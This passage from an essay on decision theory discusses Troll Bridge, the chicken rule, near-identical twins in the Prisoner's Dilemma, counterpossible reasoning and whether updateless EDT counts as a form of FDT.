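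The agent also decides wrongly in the probabilistic version. Its probability distribution now gives zero to anything its logic can refute, and it conditions on each action, as EDT requires. Since it cannot condition on an event with zero probability, it follows what Demski calls a chicken rule and crosses at once if it ever assigns zero probability to crossing. The troll counts this as a stupid reason to cross and blows up the bridge only in that case.

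Suppose again that S has a proof. The agent is then certain that crossing leads to −10, so maximising expected utility would not lead it to cross. It would cross only because of the chicken rule, in which case the troll blows up the bridge. So if S has a proof, S is true, and by Löb's theorem, S again has a proof. The agent therefore assigns crossing an expected utility of −10 and does not cross.

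The agent refuses to cross regardless of the size of the loss from the explosion. If the loss were only 0.000001, an agent that thought it had an even chance of crossing safely should value crossing at almost 5, but this agent would still stay. It may be nearly certain that its logic is sound, but given that it crosses, it is certain that its reasoning has gone wrong, because it would cross for no other reason.

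Demski calls this "the real smoking lesion". Faulty logic takes the place of the lesion because it would cause both the crossing and the explosion. The agent does not cross because crossing would be a sign of bad logic, as an EDT agent might avoid smoking because it is a sign of the lesion. Being updateless does not help, since the agent has observed nothing and would instead have to disregard a proof.

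An agent that intervenes can do better. In the purely logical version, suppose the agent's graph has no arrow from N to the consistency of arithmetic, and the agent gives inconsistency a probability of e. Setting N to "cross" does not change e, so crossing is worth 10 × (1 − e) − 10 × e = 10 − 20e. The agent crosses if e is below one half. In the exchange, Demski gave Troll Bridge as the place to look for a real difference between the two kinds of theory, and said that EDT fails there while versions of FDT "will often succeed".

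The word "often" matters because we drew the graph for the agent in this calculation. Troll Bridge was originally a counterexample to a proposed definition of logical counterfactuals based on proof length, so some theories that do not simply condition also fail. The agent also cannot just drop the chicken rule, because without it, an agent that proved it would not take an action could then prove anything about that action and reject the action for no good reason.

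The agent can't reliably learn to avoid this problem from experience either. Demski describes an agent that faces the bridge repeatedly and crosses safely for a long time, then discovers the proof and stops crossing. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* points out that an agent with somewhat loose logical reasoning may escape the proof, but only by luck.

Some readers think the agent is right to stay. One commenter argued that if the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and so must have proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent reasoner can do. Demski replied that a chess player who wants to know where a move would lead should not begin by assuming that she must have gone mad to make it. She might then avoid a good move only because it looked mad, when it looked mad only because she always avoided it. I find this reply persuasive against the probabilistic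 agent, which gives up a large gain to avoid a trivial loss, but less persuasive against the agent that needs proofs, which has no way of weighing a small risk.

### Twins who are not quite identical

The 2022 post *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* argues that the agent who intervenes defects. The usual argument for cooperating with a twin assumes that both players compute exactly the same function. But real agents can only approximate an ideal decision theory, and they will use different shortcuts and amounts of computing power. Their functions are then different mathematical objects, with separate nodes N₁ and N₂, both downstream of a node for what the ideal theory recommends.

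This violates the condition under which the two rules agree, because N₁ now has a parent. If the first player intervenes on N₁, she cuts the arrow from the ideal theory to N₁ and leaves N₂ unchanged. If she conditions on N₁, she learns something about the ideal recommendation and therefore about N₂.

Suppose she thinks the ideal theory is equally likely to recommend cooperating or defecting, and that each player independently follows its recommendation 90% of the time. Given that she cooperates, the other player cooperates with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Given that she defects, the probability is 0.18. With the payoffs used earlier ($1,000,000 each for mutual cooperation, $1,000 each for mutual defection, and $1,001,000 for defecting alone), her options are worth:

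| | Conditioning on N₁ | Intervening on N₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | $820,000 | $500,000 |
| Defect | $181,000 | $501,000 |

The evidential agent cooperates, and the other defects for the same reason a CDT agent would. If both players intervene, both defect, even though they are very similar and each would do far better if both cooperated. The companion paper by Levinstein and Soares claims that an FDT agent cooperates with someone who runs "a close approximation" of her algorithm. The 2022 author found no explanation there of why an approximation should be enough.

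An FDT agent might reply that the other player could be running exactly her function. The author answers that there are countless ways to approximate a theory, so the chance of a perfect match is too small to matter. But whether a chance is too small to matter depends on the stakes. Here a perfect match is worth $1,000,000 to her and cooperating costs $1,000, so she should cooperate if the chance of a match is above 0.001. The author's answer is stronger in dilemmas with less extreme payoffs, where she would need a much higher chance.

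The players might also follow the ideal theory exactly in simple problems, including this one, and approximate it only in hard ones. The author treats each node as a complete table of recommendations, so this helps only if the two players draw the line between simple and hard problems in the same place. That seems too strict, because if both players compute the same answer to this problem by the same method, it is hard to see why a difference in how they handle a hard problem such as chess should matter.

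A commenter objected to the whole picture on similar grounds, arguing that people add logical nodes to a model as a practical way to predict what happens when they decide, and that different agents may reasonably draw them differently. On this view, the player could intervene on the shared node, as if she were choosing for the ideal theory. If each player still departs from the recommendation 10% of the time, cooperation is then worth $900,100 and defection $100,900. The author had considered a version of this and doubted that it was stable. A player who imagines herself as the ideal theorist facing a mere imitator may expect the imitator to cooperate whatever she does. She then defects, and so does the other player, who reasons the same way.

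The evidential agent's advantage in the table also lasts only as long as she is unsure what the ideal theory recommends. If she becomes certain that it recommends cooperation, she expects the other player to cooperate 90% of the time whatever she does, so defecting is worth $1,000 more. The tickle defence now works against her, because self-knowledge removes a correlation she was relying on. Demski argued similarly in the exchange that, in Newcomb's problem, an EDT agent will learn to take both boxes if the predictor knows her choice no better than she does.

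Being updateless would protect her if her prior dated from before she worked out the ideal recommendation. But she worked it out by reasoning rather than observation, and neither rule specifies whether she should set aside her conclusions as well as her observations.

The 2022 author concludes that each theory is correct by its own standard and that there is no neutral measure of success for comparing them. Someone who wants an updateless theory that cooperates with similar opponents, and not just with exact copies, has a reason to prefer the evidential one.

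### False suppositions on either rule

Both rules require the agent to consider outputs that her function does not in fact return. FDT does this by intervening on a graph. The intervention overrides whatever the function would have returned, so the agent can evaluate an output even if she is certain that it is not the actual one. But nobody yet knows how to obtain the graph, and Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT's main drawback compared with CDT is that it lacks an account of such impossible suppositions.

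They consider one way around it. An agent could ask what would follow if she used a different function, rather than if her own function returned something different, and then copy the best one. But in Newcomb's problem, the predictor has modelled the function she actually uses. To get the right answer, she must imagine the predictor treating that function as if it behaved like the one she is considering, which is the impossible supposition she hoped to avoid.

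*Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, by Soares and Fallenstein, discusses two methods for making such suppositions precise, one that uses graphs and another that searches for proofs. The proof-based method can go wrong, as it does in Troll Bridge. The graph-based method has a different problem with the inexact twins, because two modellers can draw different nodes for the same pair of players and reach opposite conclusions about whether to cooperate.

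The evidential rule does not need a graph, but it needs probabilities conditional on sentences that may be logically false. In their ninth footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares write an evidential counterpart of equation (4) that conditions on the function's output instead of intervening on it. They do not adopt it, because they have no formal definition of probability conditional on a logically false sentence. If the agent has already proved that her function returns "refuse", the sentence "my function returns 'pay'" has probability zero and she cannot condition on it.

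She might avoid this by always staying slightly uncertain about what she will do. But then the value she assigns to an unlikely option depends on what would explain her taking it. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with an EDT agent who can take either $1 or $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray makes her take the option she would otherwise have rejected, and she then needs a $1,000 medical check-up. If she believes that she nearly always takes the $1, then taking the $100 is evidence that a ray has struck her, and she expects to lose $900. So she takes the $1, which makes her belief true.

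An agent who conditions on the output of her function avoids this problem. The ray makes her action differ from what her function returns, so "my function returns 'take $100'" is no evidence of a ray. But conditioning on the function's output does not remove the misleading correlation in cases like Troll Bridge, where the suspicious explanation for crossing lies in the logic she uses to reason about her function.

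The evidential rule seems to me easier to apply for ordinary purposes, because it needs only a probability distribution, while FDT also needs a graph of logical dependence. But the evidential rule is weak when an agent knows a lot about itself, which is when we most want a theory of agents who reason about their own decision functions.

Scott Garrabrant's position in the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory* fits this division. He said he partly held the view that updateless EDT is correct for an ideal reasoner who identifies with her algorithm. He thought EDT was right in the way Bayesian probability theory is right, and that CDT was an uglier theory that gives the same answers under ideal conditions. But no agent who is part of the world she reasons about is ideal, and pretending to be may end in catastrophe. He thought CDT's structure comes closer to coping with imperfect beliefs. Demski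 called this "Scott's Paradox" and expected better concepts to resolve it, since a true ideal of rationality should give good advice to agents who actually exist.

### Does updateless EDT count as FDT?

This question divided people from the start. According to a comment by Soares that Bensinger quotes in the exchange, Wei Dai did not endorse the 2017 paper's focus on counterfactuals in the style of causal graphs. Dai hoped instead for an account based on conditioning, with a probability distribution that expresses uncertainty about logic. Soares recalled this as one reason Dai declined to be a co-author, and one reason the paper did not call its theory UDT. Soares said that he was speaking from memory and did not want to put words in Dai's mouth.

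Dai seems not to have regarded the evidential approach as finished either. In his later post *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, he lists how to define logical conditionals and counterfactuals among the open problems, and asks whether either would lead to reasonable decisions. He also describes FDT there as MIRI's "variant of UDT", whereas Levinstein and Soares had called FDT a generalization of UDT. If Dai is right, an evidential theory could be a form of UDT without being a form of FDT.

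The 2017 paper, however, supports Bensinger's statement that he and his colleagues wanted to allow versions of FDT based on conditioning, so the statement is not just a later reinterpretation. The paper's ninth footnote calls the rule based on conditioning "an evidential version of FDT" and attributes the hope for such a rule to "some functional decision theorists". The rule is updateless in the same sense as equation (4). It chooses one output at a time, but choosing policies instead of actions, as the authors prefer, would turn it into the updateless EDT rule given above.

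Updateless EDT should count as a form of FDT as long as the agent conditions on the output of her decision function. An agent who conditions on a physical fact about herself, such as a disposition in her brain, follows a different theory. A lesion could cause that disposition, and she would again avoid smoking because it would be evidence that she has the lesion.

On this reading, updateless EDT is one version of FDT, so Carlsmith's question about where the two give different verdicts needs rephrasing, as Demski's reply implied. A better question is where updateless EDT differs from equation (4), and Troll Bridge and the inexact twins are plausible answers. The claim that FDT agents cooperate with agents who resemble them is therefore incomplete until someone specifies which version of FDT they follow.
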